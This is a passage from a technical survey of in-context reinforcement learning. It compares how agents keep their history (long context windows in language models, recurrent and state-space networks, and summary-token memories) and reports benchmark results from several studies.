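The table's size would also be a problem. Suppose the robot always knew its position and direction in a 10 by 10 metre house. With steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees, there would be 19,200 states. Even with only four actions, the full table would have about 1.5 billion entries and take up 6 GB, eleven times as much as ReLIC's cache. Most entries would be zero, so a compressed version could be much smaller. Still, the table's memory use would grow with the square of the number of states, instead of with the length of the lifetime.

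### How many attempts fit in a million tokens

Language models have far longer windows than these agents. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Anthropic lists the same size for several earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

A language model also uses far more tokens per timestep, because each timestep includes a text description of the situation and often written reasoning before the action. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* describes training on simple games such as Hangman and Wordle with a window of 32,768 tokens. To ensure the full history would fit, the researchers allowed only three episodes of at most ten timesteps each, or about 1,100 tokens per timestep. At that rate, a million tokens would hold about 900 timesteps, or 90 episodes, while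 ReLIC fits about 70 times as many timesteps into a fifteenth of the tokens.

### Repeating a task for reward

Researchers first tested language models as in-context reinforcement learners on bandits. The models explored inconsistently, often needed outside help, and did worse than standard bandit algorithms. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used tasks that draw more on what a language model already knows. After each attempt, they added the answer and a numerical reward to the prompt and asked the model to try again. In one version, they alternated between asking for a completely different answer and asking for the best answer the model could give based on its earlier rewards.

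In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts using this method. Picking the best of many independent attempts solved only 49%, so having more attempts does not fully explain the improvement. The rewards came from GPT-4.1, which judged after each step of arithmetic whether 24 was still possible. No new information came from outside the model, so the history must have helped by organising the search better.

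Another experiment did give the model new information. GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 scientific papers from their titles alone, and the papers were too recent to be in its training data. Its reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, and methods based on self-criticism levelled off at about 0.45. With rewards in context, the score kept rising over 200 attempts and reached 0.59. Part of this gain could come from writing longer abstracts, which the measure doesn't penalise, but that would also be learning from reward.

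When Song and colleagues kept only the three most recent attempts in the prompt, performance dropped, so the models were also using earlier attempts. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B solved 12 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition with a window of 8,000 tokens, 13 with 16,000 and 14 with 32,000. A gain of one problem per doubling is weak evidence that length matters.

They also tested whether rewards affect the model's attention. They assigned high and low rewards at random to the same set of answers and measured how attention changed. In 597 of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, attention to an answer depended on its reward, compared with about 100 heads expected by chance.

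### Training language models to learn from their attempts

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to play Frozen Lake. The training data came from 250 maps and was divided into slices of 4,096 tokens, which contained sets of 20 to 40 episodes on the same map. The episodes were in random order, so the model had no steady improvement to imitate, unlike models trained with Algorithm Distillation. It learned to predict the future reward of each action from the history.

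On 50 new maps, the model reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes, and its average reward rose by about 900% over 30 episodes. Rentschler and Roberts had to force it to explore, so they made all its actions random in the first episode and lowered the share of random actions to zero over 20 episodes. The 900% figure overstates how much the model learned in context, because some of the improvement came from letting it choose its own actions.

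A test with changing maps gives cleaner evidence. Rentschler and Roberts switched to a new map after episode 30, when forced exploration was over, and did not tell the model. Its reward dropped and then recovered almost to its previous level, so the model could replace old information with new information from its context.

Its main weakness was exploration. In most failures, the model repeated the same loop until it ran out of moves and never saw the rest of the map. A larger window would only fill up with more repetitions of that loop. In *PARL* (2025), a language model with past rewards in its prompt had a similar problem with Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering a passenger. It never made a delivery, so it had no success to learn from. In Blackjack, its average reward rose from −0.8 to 0.6, but much of that rise may have been luck, since each average covers only five hands and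 even the best strategy in ordinary blackjack loses slightly in the long run.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest rewarding actions for what they contribute to future episodes, which would encourage exploration. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, did this with Qwen3-4B, using lifetimes of three episodes. The model writes a short reflection after each failed attempt, and training rewards it for later as well as immediate success. With the same number of training attempts, it outperformed the same model trained on single episodes by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

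Without such training, Qwen3-4B benefited little from its history. On Minesweeper, it won 4.5% of games in one attempt and 8.6% within three when it simply tried again, compared with 5.5% and 9.8% when it could reflect on its failures. Either way, the two extra attempts raised its win rate by only about 4 percentage points, even though the earlier attempts fit easily in the window and showed where some of the mines were.

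The experiment with the 32,768-token window supports the same conclusion. After training on lifetimes of three episodes in five games, Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Neither game was in its training data. Training did not lengthen the model's window, so the gain came from using the window better.

*VLRLA* (2026) describes a similar effect in a robot policy. The robot was told to put a power adapter on "the plate", but the table held a green plate and a yellow one, and only the right one earned a reward. The robot succeeded more often once it had the reward from its first episode in context. It needs to remember just one bit, so the experiment tests whether it can use feedback at all and does not test long windows.

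### Learning or just more attempts

A history of past attempts can even hurt performance. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language models tend to repeat an action they have just seen fail, because having the action in context makes them more likely to produce it again. Estimates that treat the attempts as independent therefore greatly overstate the chance of success within three tries. The paper concludes that extra attempts help only if something makes them differ.

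Better tests compare an agent that remembers with one that doesn't. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), all methods share a first attempt at a task. If it fails, each method tries again from the same starting point, one of them with no memory of the failure. *Seq@K* (2026) measures success within K attempts when the model gets feedback after each failure. Models can rank differently on this measure than on K independent attempts, so a model that is good at solving tasks isn't necessarily good at learning from its mistakes.

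The answer also depends on the length of the task. *SEAR* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, found that three short attempts did as well as one long session when the model succeeded early. The long session was better only when a short attempt would have ended before the first success.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) covers much longer tasks in software, science, mathematics and games, allowing at least 12 hours for each. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts that started from nothing. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 out of 100 and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so building on accumulated experience scored about 7 points higher than starting over and keeping the best result.

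### Where improvement levels off

*EdgeBench* also compares window sizes. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a window of 1 million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. The gap shrank slightly as the history got longer, though it should have grown if the smaller window were making the agent lose more and more of its experience. One reason may be that the agent could save code and notes in files with either window, so it didn't have to keep everything in context.

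Differences between models were larger. With the same 256,000-token window, GPT-5.4 scored 39.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 48.4 after 12 hours on the full set of 134 tasks. This 9-point gap is about twice what Opus 4.8 gained from a window five times as long. Some of the gap may reflect knowledge from GPT-5.5's training, since the scores don't separate prior knowledge from learning during the tasks.

All five models in the study improved more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. The average score over many tasks closely follows the curve

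S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. S is the best score so far, so it can never fall. The ceiling applies to a particular model over the range of times tested and isn't an absolute limit.

Individual tasks progress much less smoothly. In one, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 solutions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in a few large jumps.

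ByteDance's researchers explain the average curve with a model in which each solved part of a task makes related parts easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left that it can solve. This explanation does not depend on the context window. Runs with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens follow the same type of curve, so the longer window raised the scores but did not stop them from levelling off.

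## Fixed-size recurrent memory

Attention over the full history needs memory that grows as the agent plays. A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed-size state, a list of numbers that it updates at every timestep. The 2016 agents that started the field used recurrent networks.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a GRU that receives the latest observation, action and reward at each timestep, plus a flag marking the end of an episode. The GRU keeps its state across episodes and clears it only when a new task begins. The name RL² refers to one learner inside another, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the state. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) developed the same idea in parallel. Its network was an LSTM, a relative of the GRU, according to *A Survey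 of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020).

In the bandit experiments of Duan and colleagues, the state had 256 numbers, or about one kilobyte. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent earned 438.9 on average. Random choice earned 249.6, and the Gittins index, a classic method that is close to optimal here, earned 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The state was therefore large enough to support a better strategy than the one found by reinforcement learning.

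On random tasks with ten states and five actions, RL² scored 4% more than the best conventional algorithm over lifetimes of 10 episodes, but 3% less over lifetimes of 100. Duan and colleagues suggest that outer training becomes harder as lifetimes grow. Their discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, since it reduces a reward 500 timesteps away to 0.7% of its value.

### How a state holds the past

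The simplest recurrent memory is linear:

h_k = A h_(k−1) + B x_k

y_k = C h_k

Here x_k is the input at timestep k, h_k is the state, and y_k is the output that the rest of the network uses to choose an action. Outer training sets the matrices A, B and C. If the state starts at zero, substituting the first equation into itself gives

h_k = B x_k + A B x_(k−1) + A² B x_(k−2) + … + A^(k−1) B x_1.

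This sum includes every timestep of the lifetime, so no timestep suddenly drops out when it reaches a certain age. The weight of an old timestep depends on A. If the state is a single number, an input's weight decays with time just as a distant reward's does under a discount factor. It decays about ten times more slowly when A is 0.999 than when A is 0.99, and not at all when A is 1.

However, a state that never fades is a running total. If 1,000 rewards add up to 600, the total doesn't show when they came or which actions earned them. A state of d numbers can keep at most d such totals, however many timesteps are added to it. Once there are more than d inputs, different histories can produce the same state, as in the counting argument.

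For some tasks, such as a Bernoulli bandit, an agent needs only totals. If A and B are both the identity matrix, and each input has a 1 in the entry for the arm-result pair that just occurred and 0 everywhere else, the state counts each arm's wins and losses, which a UCB rule uses to choose the next arm.

GRUs and LSTMs add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each entry in the state to overwrite. The network computes them from its input and state. Newer networks such as Mamba and RWKV-7 also make the update depend on the input. A gated network can keep the location of a key in its state through hundreds of uneventful timesteps and replace it when the key appears somewhere else, but it has to learn to do so during outer training.

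### Training through every update

For a network to learn to store information from timestep 1 for use at timestep 1,000, outer training has to pass the gradient, which determines how the weights change, back through 999 updates. In the linear case, each update multiplies the gradient by A. Over 1,000 updates, a factor of 0.99 shrinks the gradient to 0.004% of its size, and a factor of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times larger. Duan and colleagues chose a GRU because its gates reduce both problems.

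Computing the gradient also requires the intermediate results of every update, which take up memory during training even though the agent's state stays small. Researchers therefore often cut a lifetime into segments. The state passes from one segment to the next, but the gradient stops at the boundary. As with the Adaptive Agent's stored activations, the network gets no direct training signal to store information that is useful only in a later segment. For example, it would be hard for the network to learn to remember a coloured light from the first episode that matters only in the tenth.

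The trained length can therefore become the new limit. Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, with two episodes per maze, and then let it play five. Its average successful route fell from 52.4 timesteps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, then rose to 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 in the next three. The maze and target stayed the same, so the agent only needed to repeat what it had just done, and the size of its state didn't change. But it had never trained on a third episode. Even in the second, it sometimes lost track of the target and searched again, which the researchers attributed to weak outer training.

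### Recurrent networks against transformers

Laskin and colleagues found that Algorithm Distillation works with an LSTM, but less well than with a transformer. When they trained RL² agents on Dark Room, the two networks reached similar final scores, but the transformer's training was less stable, so they used an LSTM for their other RL² experiments. The training method may explain why the transformer did better only with Algorithm Distillation. Imitation supplies a target action at every timestep, while reinforcement learning gives a much noisier signal that often makes transformers harder to train.

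The Adaptive Agent's world placed heavier demands on memory than Dark Room did. An agent with only a GRU for memory failed to adapt there, but adding attention to the recurrent network recovered most of the transformer's performance. This suggests that the agent needed to look up particular moments from its past, such as the one time it combined the wrong pair of objects. The result doesn't show whether the GRU's state was too small or the GRU had failed to learn what to store in it.

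The ranking can also depend on how long a task lasts. *Memory Gym* (2023) compares a GRU with a Transformer-XL on memory tasks in finite and endless versions. The transformer did better on some of the finite tasks, but the GRU did better on all three endless ones, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had favoured transformers. The gap was largest in Endless Mortar Mayhem, where the agent must carry out a growing list of commands. These tasks test memory within one long episode, so they are only indirect evidence about learning across episodes.

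### State-space layers

GRUs are slow to train on long histories because their updates must be computed one after another. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker et al., 2023) avoids this by using S5, a network that stacks linear recurrences with nonlinear layers between them.

Two consecutive linear updates can be combined into one. If the first multiplies the state by A₁ and adds b₁, and the second multiplies by A₂ and adds b₂, together they multiply by A₂A₁ and add A₂b₁ + b₂. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in parallel, then repeatedly merge the results. With enough processors, 1,024 timesteps take 10 rounds of merging instead of 1,024 sequential updates. A GRU's updates are nonlinear and can't be merged this way.

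Reinforcement learning data usually comes in fixed-length stretches, and one stretch may contain the end of one lifetime and the start of the next. A GRU can clear its state at the boundary, but the original S5 could not do so in the middle of a merged calculation. Lu and colleagues flagged each update that starts a new lifetime. When the later of two updates is flagged, the merged result keeps only that update, so nothing carries over from the previous lifetime. They proved that updates with flags can still be merged in any grouping.

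The first test used the same kind of task as AMAGO's longest test, with a cue at the start that matters only at the end. In the typical run, S5 and a transformer both got a perfect score, but an LSTM did not. S5 also ran nearly twice as fast as the LSTM. The transformer was so slow on long sequences that Lu and colleagues left it out of their later experiments.

In a harder test of recall, the agent sees one of four card suits at each timestep and must name the suit from a fixed number of timesteps earlier. The state has to keep the recent suits in order and update them at every timestep, so running totals don't help. In the hard version, S5 scored 0.91 and a GRU scored −0.46, almost the same as a network with no memory (−0.48). The best of the other networks in an earlier study scored 0.19.

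The GRU is unlikely to have failed for lack of space. A suit takes two bits, so a state of 256 32-bit numbers could in principle hold about 4,000 suits. A linear recurrence does not guarantee success, since S4D, another state-space network, scored −0.49 in the earlier study. That study gave the networks states of equal size, while Lu and colleagues gave them about the same number of weights, which may have left S5 with a larger state than it would otherwise have had.

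Another experiment compared how well S5 and a GRU learn across episodes. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without seeing any velocities. A random transformation scrambled its observations and actions, so in each lifetime it had to learn again what its inputs meant and what its actions did. Each training lifetime had 16 episodes and up to 6,400 timesteps. S5 scored higher than the GRU and trained twice as fast.

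Lu and colleagues then let both agents play 32 episodes. S5 kept performing well beyond the 16 episodes it had trained on, but the GRU did not, and the researchers say the GRU seemed to have overfitted to the training horizon. Both agents' states stayed the same size throughout. The type of network therefore affects how well an agent handles lifetime lengths it did not train on, as well as how much it can store.

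In the last experiment, the agent trained on six simulated physics tasks, scrambled in the same way, and had up to 1,000 timesteps to adapt. S5 learned faster than an LSTM and reached higher returns. On five new tasks, without further training, it did well on some. It failed to swing up a pendulum, a task whose observations, actions and rewards were all unlike those in training.

### Half a million timesteps in one state

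*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) applies recurrent memory to much longer histories. Its agent, OmniRL, was trained only on artificial tasks, each with 16 to 128 states, five actions, and randomly generated rewards and transition probabilities. The task generator makes the most valuable states exponentially harder to reach by random moves, so the agent has to explore systematically.

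The training histories come from several kinds of agent, including random agents, ordinary learning algorithms and experts. Like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the network learns to predict the best action, but it does so at every timestep of the history. The best action is easy to compute because each task's rules are known.

OmniRL's network is RWKV-7, with 18 layers of 8 heads. Each head stores its memory in a 64-by-64 matrix, for a total of about 590,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB at 4 bytes each. A transformer with the same layers and heads would fill that much space with the keys and values of 32 tokens. For 512,000 timesteps, it would need about 38 GB even at one token per timestep.

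The main training set has 512,000 histories of 12,000 timesteps each, which Wang and colleagues cut into segments of 2,000 timesteps. The state carries over from one segment to the next, but the gradient stops at each boundary, so no gradient connects a decision to anything more than 2,000 timesteps earlier. That probably does little harm here, because knowing where an action leads is useful almost immediately as well as much later, but the method would be less suited to the coloured light.

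When the researchers ran the trained model on histories of a million timesteps, its prediction error began to rise gradually after about 80,000 timesteps, nearly seven times the length of the training histories. The trained length was therefore not a hard limit, but it still mattered. To address this, they added a training stage with 12,000 histories of 512,000 timesteps each, without changing the size of the model's state.

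The table compares OmniRL on new random tasks with Q-learning with an exploration bonus, a conventional algorithm that learns each task from scratch. A score of 0% equals random play and 100% equals the best possible policy. The table also gives the number of timesteps each method needed to come within 1% of its own best score.

| States in the task | OmniRL's score | Timesteps | Q-learning's score | Timesteps |
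|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.3% | 2,000 | 92.0% | 297,000 |
| 32 | 90.3% | 6,500 | 84.7% | 616,000 |
| 64 | 91.3% | 7,700 | 83.7% | 1.1 million |
| 128 | 80.2% | 36,300 | 73.2% | 1.8 million |

Larger tasks took longer to learn, and on the largest, OmniRL kept improving well past 12,000 timesteps. It also reached 91.7% in a Dark Room of 10 by 10 cells, which was not in its training data. But on five-armed bandits, also absent from training, it levelled off at 82.5%, while Q-learning reached 92.1%. Ten counters are enough for such a bandit, so OmniRL's state had far more room than it needed. More likely, training on larger tasks had not prepared it well for this one.

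An earlier version of the work, *OmniRL* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), compared a different recurrent network with a Transformer-XL on recorded histories from tasks with 64 states. The transformer predicted the best action more accurately within the first 2,000 timesteps, but the recurrent network was far more accurate beyond 20,000. This would be expected if attention makes better use of recent details and a recurrent state keeps accumulating evidence once the history is longer than the transformer can attend to. The recurrent network's advantage was much smaller on tasks with 16 states, which take less experience to learn.

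How much history an agent needs also depends on how many tasks it trained on. Wang and colleagues made four training sets of 128,000 histories each, drawn from different numbers of 16-state tasks. They measured how far the prediction error fell below its level at the first timestep as the history grew.

| Training tasks | Largest fall in error on new tasks | Timesteps to an 80% fall, training tasks | Timesteps to an 80% fall, new tasks |
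|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 880 | Not reached |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | Not reached | Not reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

With 100 training tasks, the network could memorise all of them in its weights and use the history only to recognise which one it was facing. That takes few timesteps but is almost useless on a new task. With 128,000 tasks, memorising was no longer practical, so the network had to learn each task from its history, which took about six times as long even on training tasks. A test that stopped after 1,000 timesteps on familiar tasks would therefore rank the agent trained on 100 tasks above the one trained on 128,000. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend judging such agents by their performance at the end of a long history, and they say that learning a wider range of tasks requires long contexts.

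## Summaries and retrieval in place of the full history

A recurrent network has to fit its whole past, including the latest timestep, into a small state. Full-history attention keeps every timestep exactly, but the memory it needs grows throughout the agent's lifetime. Several recent agents combine the two approaches. They attend exactly to the last few dozen or few hundred timesteps and store everything older in a form that takes less memory or compute.

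An agent can keep its older history as a growing list of short summaries, a fixed-size set of tokens that it keeps rewriting, or a store of old episodes that it searches when needed. Summary tokens first appeared in language models. In *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer this kind of memory for reinforcement learning from recorded data.

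### One summary for each stretch of history

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) divides a lifetime into segments of 256 timesteps. At the end of each segment, the network processes 32 extra tokens, which attend to the segment and to all earlier summaries. Their outputs become the segment's summary. The agent then drops the segment's timesteps and keeps the summary. At timestep 1,000, for example, it attends to three summaries (96 tokens) and the 232 timesteps of the current segment, for a total of 328 tokens instead of 1,000. The network learns from reward what to put in a summary, because a poor summary leads to poor actions later.

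Memo was tested on ReLIC's task, in which a robot searches unfamiliar houses for small objects, with a new training set of 11,100 object arrangements. Lifetimes lasted 4,096 timesteps in training and 32,000 in testing. Memo's success rate levelled off near 60% and was on average 7.5% higher than a full-history transformer's, with an eighth of the tokens. By the end of the test, Memo needed about a tenth of the transformer's memory and a quarter of its arithmetic per action, and it chose actions about twice as fast.

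Memo's summaries contain no information that the full history lacks, so its advantage over the full-history agent may come from faster learning. After 700 million timesteps of outer training, Memo already had a higher success rate than the full-history agent had after a billion. An agent has to learn to find the useful parts of a long history, and Memo has far fewer tokens to search.

Both agents improved for about 10,000 timesteps, roughly 2.5 times the length of a training lifetime, and then got worse. To test whether the training length was the cause, Gupta and colleagues trained both for another 500 million timesteps on lifetimes of 16,384. Both agents then did better over the 32,000-timestep test, and Memo found shorter routes. Memo's best success rate and efficiency were still above those of the full-history agent, but its performance declined slightly after about 25,000 timesteps,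 or 1.5 times the new training length. The full-history agent maintained its performance until the test ended, at about twice the training length.

Memo's performance declines because it keeps too many summaries, not because it is missing information. In another test, Gupta and colleagues limited Memo to 1,024 tokens, using the agents trained on 4,096 timesteps, so it had to delete its oldest summaries. This version held its performance for the whole test and did better than the version that kept all of them.

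Position numbers are a likely reason for Memo's decline. Memo numbers its summary tokens in order. During training it always had fewer than 20 earlier summaries, but by the end of the test it had more than 120, many with position numbers that had not occurred in training. The full-history agent uses ReLIC's scheme, which restarts the timestep count in every episode. This may be why it held up for longer. Gupta and colleagues leave the cause of Memo's decline open, but they suspect that position numbers caused a variant of the method to fail past its training length.

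The same test affected the full-history agent much more. Its success rate dropped sharply when it could keep only its last 6,000 timesteps. That window is longer than a whole training lifetime, so the loss of old episodes can hardly be the only cause. A transformer trained with access to its full history may not work well with a sliding window.

Memo's store still grows, at about an eighth of the usual rate. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version in which each new summary replaces the last, so the store stays the same size. Its success rate was about 5% lower, even with twice as many tokens per summary, and its training became unstable with four times as many.

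Memo keeps every summary, and the paper attributes its advantage over a fixed-size version, in which each summary replaces the last, to the training signal. In Memo, a decision in the sixteenth segment can attend directly to the first summary, so the gradient from that decision reaches the summary directly. In the fixed-size version, the gradient has to pass through every rewrite in between. In a corridor task where a cue at the start determines the correct turn at the end, the fixed-size version needed ten times as much training as Memo to reach a perfect score, and it never kept that score for three checkpoints in a row.

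### Rewriting a fixed set of tokens

Ma and colleagues built a fixed-size memory for Algorithm Distillation and called the result Recurrent Algorithm Distillation. The agent keeps recent timesteps in a buffer. When the buffer is full, a second transformer reads the buffer and the current memory tokens and proposes new ones. A gate then blends the old and new tokens:

z_new = (1 − g) · z_old + g · (c + δ)

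Here z_old is the old memory, c is the proposal, δ is a learned correction, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes separately for each entry. An entry with g = 0 does not change. If g is 0.1 at every rewrite, the original value still has a weight of 35% after ten rewrites.

This is similar to the gate in a GRU, but the network uses it much less often. In the bandit experiments, the buffer holds 50 timesteps and keeps the latest 5 after each rewrite, so the agent rewrites its memory every 45 timesteps. It makes 6 rewrites over 300 timesteps, while a GRU would make 300 updates. The memory has 15 tokens of 64 numbers each, or 3,840 bytes at 4 bytes per number.

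In the first stage of outer training, the second transformer learns to compress stretches of history so that another network can reconstruct them. In the second stage, the whole system learns to predict the source algorithm's actions, which teaches it to keep the information that matters for choosing the next action.

Ma and colleagues tested this on Delayed-Bandit, their bandit task with a delay between two sets of 50 pulls. The source algorithm is UCB, whose counts don't change during the delay, so the length of the delay doesn't affect it. All the agents trained with a delay of 50 timesteps.

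At that delay, the recurrent agent didn't have to explore again, unlike the short-window agent, and it had lower regret than the long-window agent. At delays of 100 and 200, which weren't used in training, the recurrent agent still matched UCB, while the long-window agent did much worse.

The long-window agent was at a disadvantage, however, because every choice it made after a delay of 100 relied on positions it hadn't trained on. It learns a separate vector for each of the 900 token positions in its window, but its training histories had only 150 timesteps, or 450 tokens, so training never adjusted the vectors for positions 451 to 900. After that delay, the second set of pulls begins at timestep 151, which starts at token 451. The recurrent agent restarts its position count after each rewrite, so it never uses an untrained position. The result shows that a small memory can carry the information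 across a longer delay than any in training, but it doesn't rule out that a long window could do the same with a different way of numbering positions.

The recurrent agent also needs less computation for each action:

| Task | Algorithm Distillation, operations per action | Recurrent version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed-Bandit, short window | 59.8 million | 43.0 million | 0.72 |
| Delayed-Bandit, long window | 263.4 million | 43.0 million | 0.16 |
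| Dark Room | 144.8 million | 27.8 million | 0.19 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 203.4 million | 85.9 million | 0.42 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 1.84 billion | 130.6 million | 0.07 |

The agent with memory tokens earned more reward than ordinary Algorithm Distillation in Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, and generally did as well or better with the robot arm. Excluding the bandit task, which had a short window, the reduction in context length was smallest in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent had 60 memory tokens and a buffer about twice as long as in Dark Room. Ma and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and the difficulty of preserving useful information.

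During outer training on Delayed-Bandit, the recurrent agent learned more slowly than both ordinary agents. It needed about 60,000 weight updates to reach its best performance, in addition to 20,000 for learning to compress. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation, since the gradient has to pass back through the rewrites. In Dark Key-to-Door, they passed it back through only the latest five.

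### Eight times the training length

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests how long a fixed-size summary stays useful. Its agent, Recurrent Summary Memory, has a buffer of 32 timesteps and a summary of four tokens. When the buffer is full and another timestep arrives, the network replaces the summary with four new tokens based on the old summary and the buffer, then empties the buffer. There is no gate, so anything worth keeping has to be written out again each time. The agent trains with AMAGO's reinforcement learning method, and the gradient passes through every rewrite.

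The agent stores 249.9 KB in total, however long it plays. The attention cache for the buffer takes up nearly all of this, and the summary takes about 4 KB. A full-history version of the same transformer adds 6 KB at every timestep, or about 5 GB a day for a robot acting ten times a second.

One of the tests was a version of Dark Key-to-Door in a room of 8 by 8 cells. An episode has at most 50 moves, and the agent can see whether it is holding the key. Wang and colleagues trained every agent with the same method on 8 million timesteps of experience, divided into lifetimes of 500 timesteps. They then let the agents play for 4,000 timesteps in each new room. The scores below are averages over three training runs and 256 such rooms.

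| Agent | Doors in the first 500 timesteps | Doors in the last 500 of 4,000 | Largest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Summary Memory | 29.1 | 46.0 | 249.9 KB |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 3.1 KB |
| Memo, fixed segment length | 26.8 | 31.4 | 3.24 MB |
| Full-history attention | 27.4 | 28.2 | 24.58 MB |
| Memo, as published | 29.6 | 10.6 | 3.24 MB |
| Sliding window of 40 timesteps | 24.1 | 4.9 | 246.1 KB |
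| Recurrent Summary Memory with no summary carried over | 2.0 | 2.9 | 249.9 KB |

The first 500 timesteps include the search for the key and door, so an agent that remembers them should score higher later. Recurrent Summary Memory reached 46 doors, or about one every 11 timesteps. By then it had rewritten its summary about 125 times, compared with about 15 times in a training lifetime.

Within the trained length, the top five agents were too close to rank. They separated only later, and untrained positions may again explain much of the gap. The full-history agent, the sliding window and Memo all reach position numbers that didn't occur in training. The two agents at the top of the table avoid this, because Recurrent Summary Memory restarts its numbering with each segment and the GRU doesn't number timesteps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for the sliding window and say that its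 late score is not a clean test of summaries. The first 500 timesteps give a fairer comparison, since every position in them occurred in training. Over those timesteps the sliding window was behind by an average of 5 doors, and it was behind in all three training runs, so information from more than 40 timesteps ago does help.

Full-history attention can work at this distance. ReLIC also ran for eight times its training length, and its success rate didn't fall. The result of 28.2 doors therefore applies only to one full-history transformer with ordinary position numbers, and the table doesn't show how a version with ReLIC's numbering would have done.

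The results for Memo are hard to reconcile with those of Gupta and colleagues, who found that keeping all summaries worked better than replacing them, in a test that also ran to about eight times the training length. The difference may arise because their houses contained about 30 objects, while this room has only two things to remember. Wang and colleagues also adapted Memo to their own transformer and trained it on far less experience. Varying the segment length at random during training had opposite effects in the two studies. Gupta and colleagues did much worse without it, but here it cut Memo's late score from 31.4 to 10.6. That score is weak evidence of the best a growing set of summaries can do.

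The second long test used MazeRunner, where the agent has to reach three goals in order in an unfamiliar maze without knowing which action moves it in which direction. After 4,000 timesteps in one maze, Recurrent Summary Memory was reaching 26.6 goals per 500 timesteps, the GRU 19.1, Memo 1.8 and the full-history agent 0.8. When Wang and colleagues erased Memo's memory at the start of every episode, its score rose to 22.2. As in the house search, Memo did better with fewer summaries. Erasing didn't help the full-history agent, which scored 0.7, so its accumulated history can't fully explain its low score.

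### What the agent uses its summary for

Wang and colleagues tested whether a trained agent with a summary still relies mostly on its buffer by interfering with the summary during play. Resetting the summary at the end of every segment removed its benefit on all four of their benchmarks. When they left the summary in place but stopped the agent from attending to it, the agent did no better in Dark Key-to-Door than one trained without a summary. Blocking the earlier timesteps in the buffer hurt performance about as much, so the agent needs both.

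They also swapped summaries between rooms. An agent that received another room's summary was far more likely to go first to the cell where that room's key had been. It also completed fewer doors over the rest of its lifetime than an agent whose summary they had erased once.

The number of summary tokens had very little effect. Over the last 500 timesteps, agents with 1, 4, 8 and 16 summary tokens completed 45.3, 46.0, 45.3 and 45.9 doors, respectively. This is not very surprising, because storing the two locations takes only 12 bits and a single token has 256 numbers.

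CountRecall is somewhat more demanding. The agent sees 104 cards from four categories and must repeatedly report how many of a given category have appeared. Recurrent Summary Memory answered 98.9% of questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for full-history attention and 68.0% for the version that doesn't carry a summary forward. When Wang and colleagues stopped the gradient at the end of each segment, accuracy fell to 91.4%. Training through the rewrites therefore helps, but most of the summary's benefit remains without it.

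How the agent updates its summary can also affect whether the summary lasts. In one variant, the network added its new tokens to the old summary instead of replacing it. This worked just as well in Dark Key-to-Door, but in the repeated maze the score fell to 5.0 goals, and the summary's values grew tens of times larger than with replacement. Replacement prevents this growth because the network rescales its output to a standard range before writing it. Wang and colleagues prove that the summary then stays within a fixed bound, however many times it is rewritten. With addition, the bound grows at every update. Ma and colleagues also compared update rules and found that their gate gave better and steadier results than plain replacement, but no experiment has compared the two over such long lifetimes.

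### When the room changes

Keeping information can be a disadvantage if the task changes. In another test, Wang and colleagues moved the key and door every 500 timesteps without resetting the agent's memory. Recurrent Summary Memory completed an average of 9.4 doors per new layout, and none of the other agents they compared completed more than 1.9.

But this average combines two very different outcomes. The agent completed at least one door in only 34% of the new layouts, and after that it did about as well as usual. In the rest it completed none. The version that carries no summary over found a door in 72% of new layouts, although it could not repeat its success. The old summary apparently kept the agent from searching properly, perhaps by sending it back to where the key used to be.

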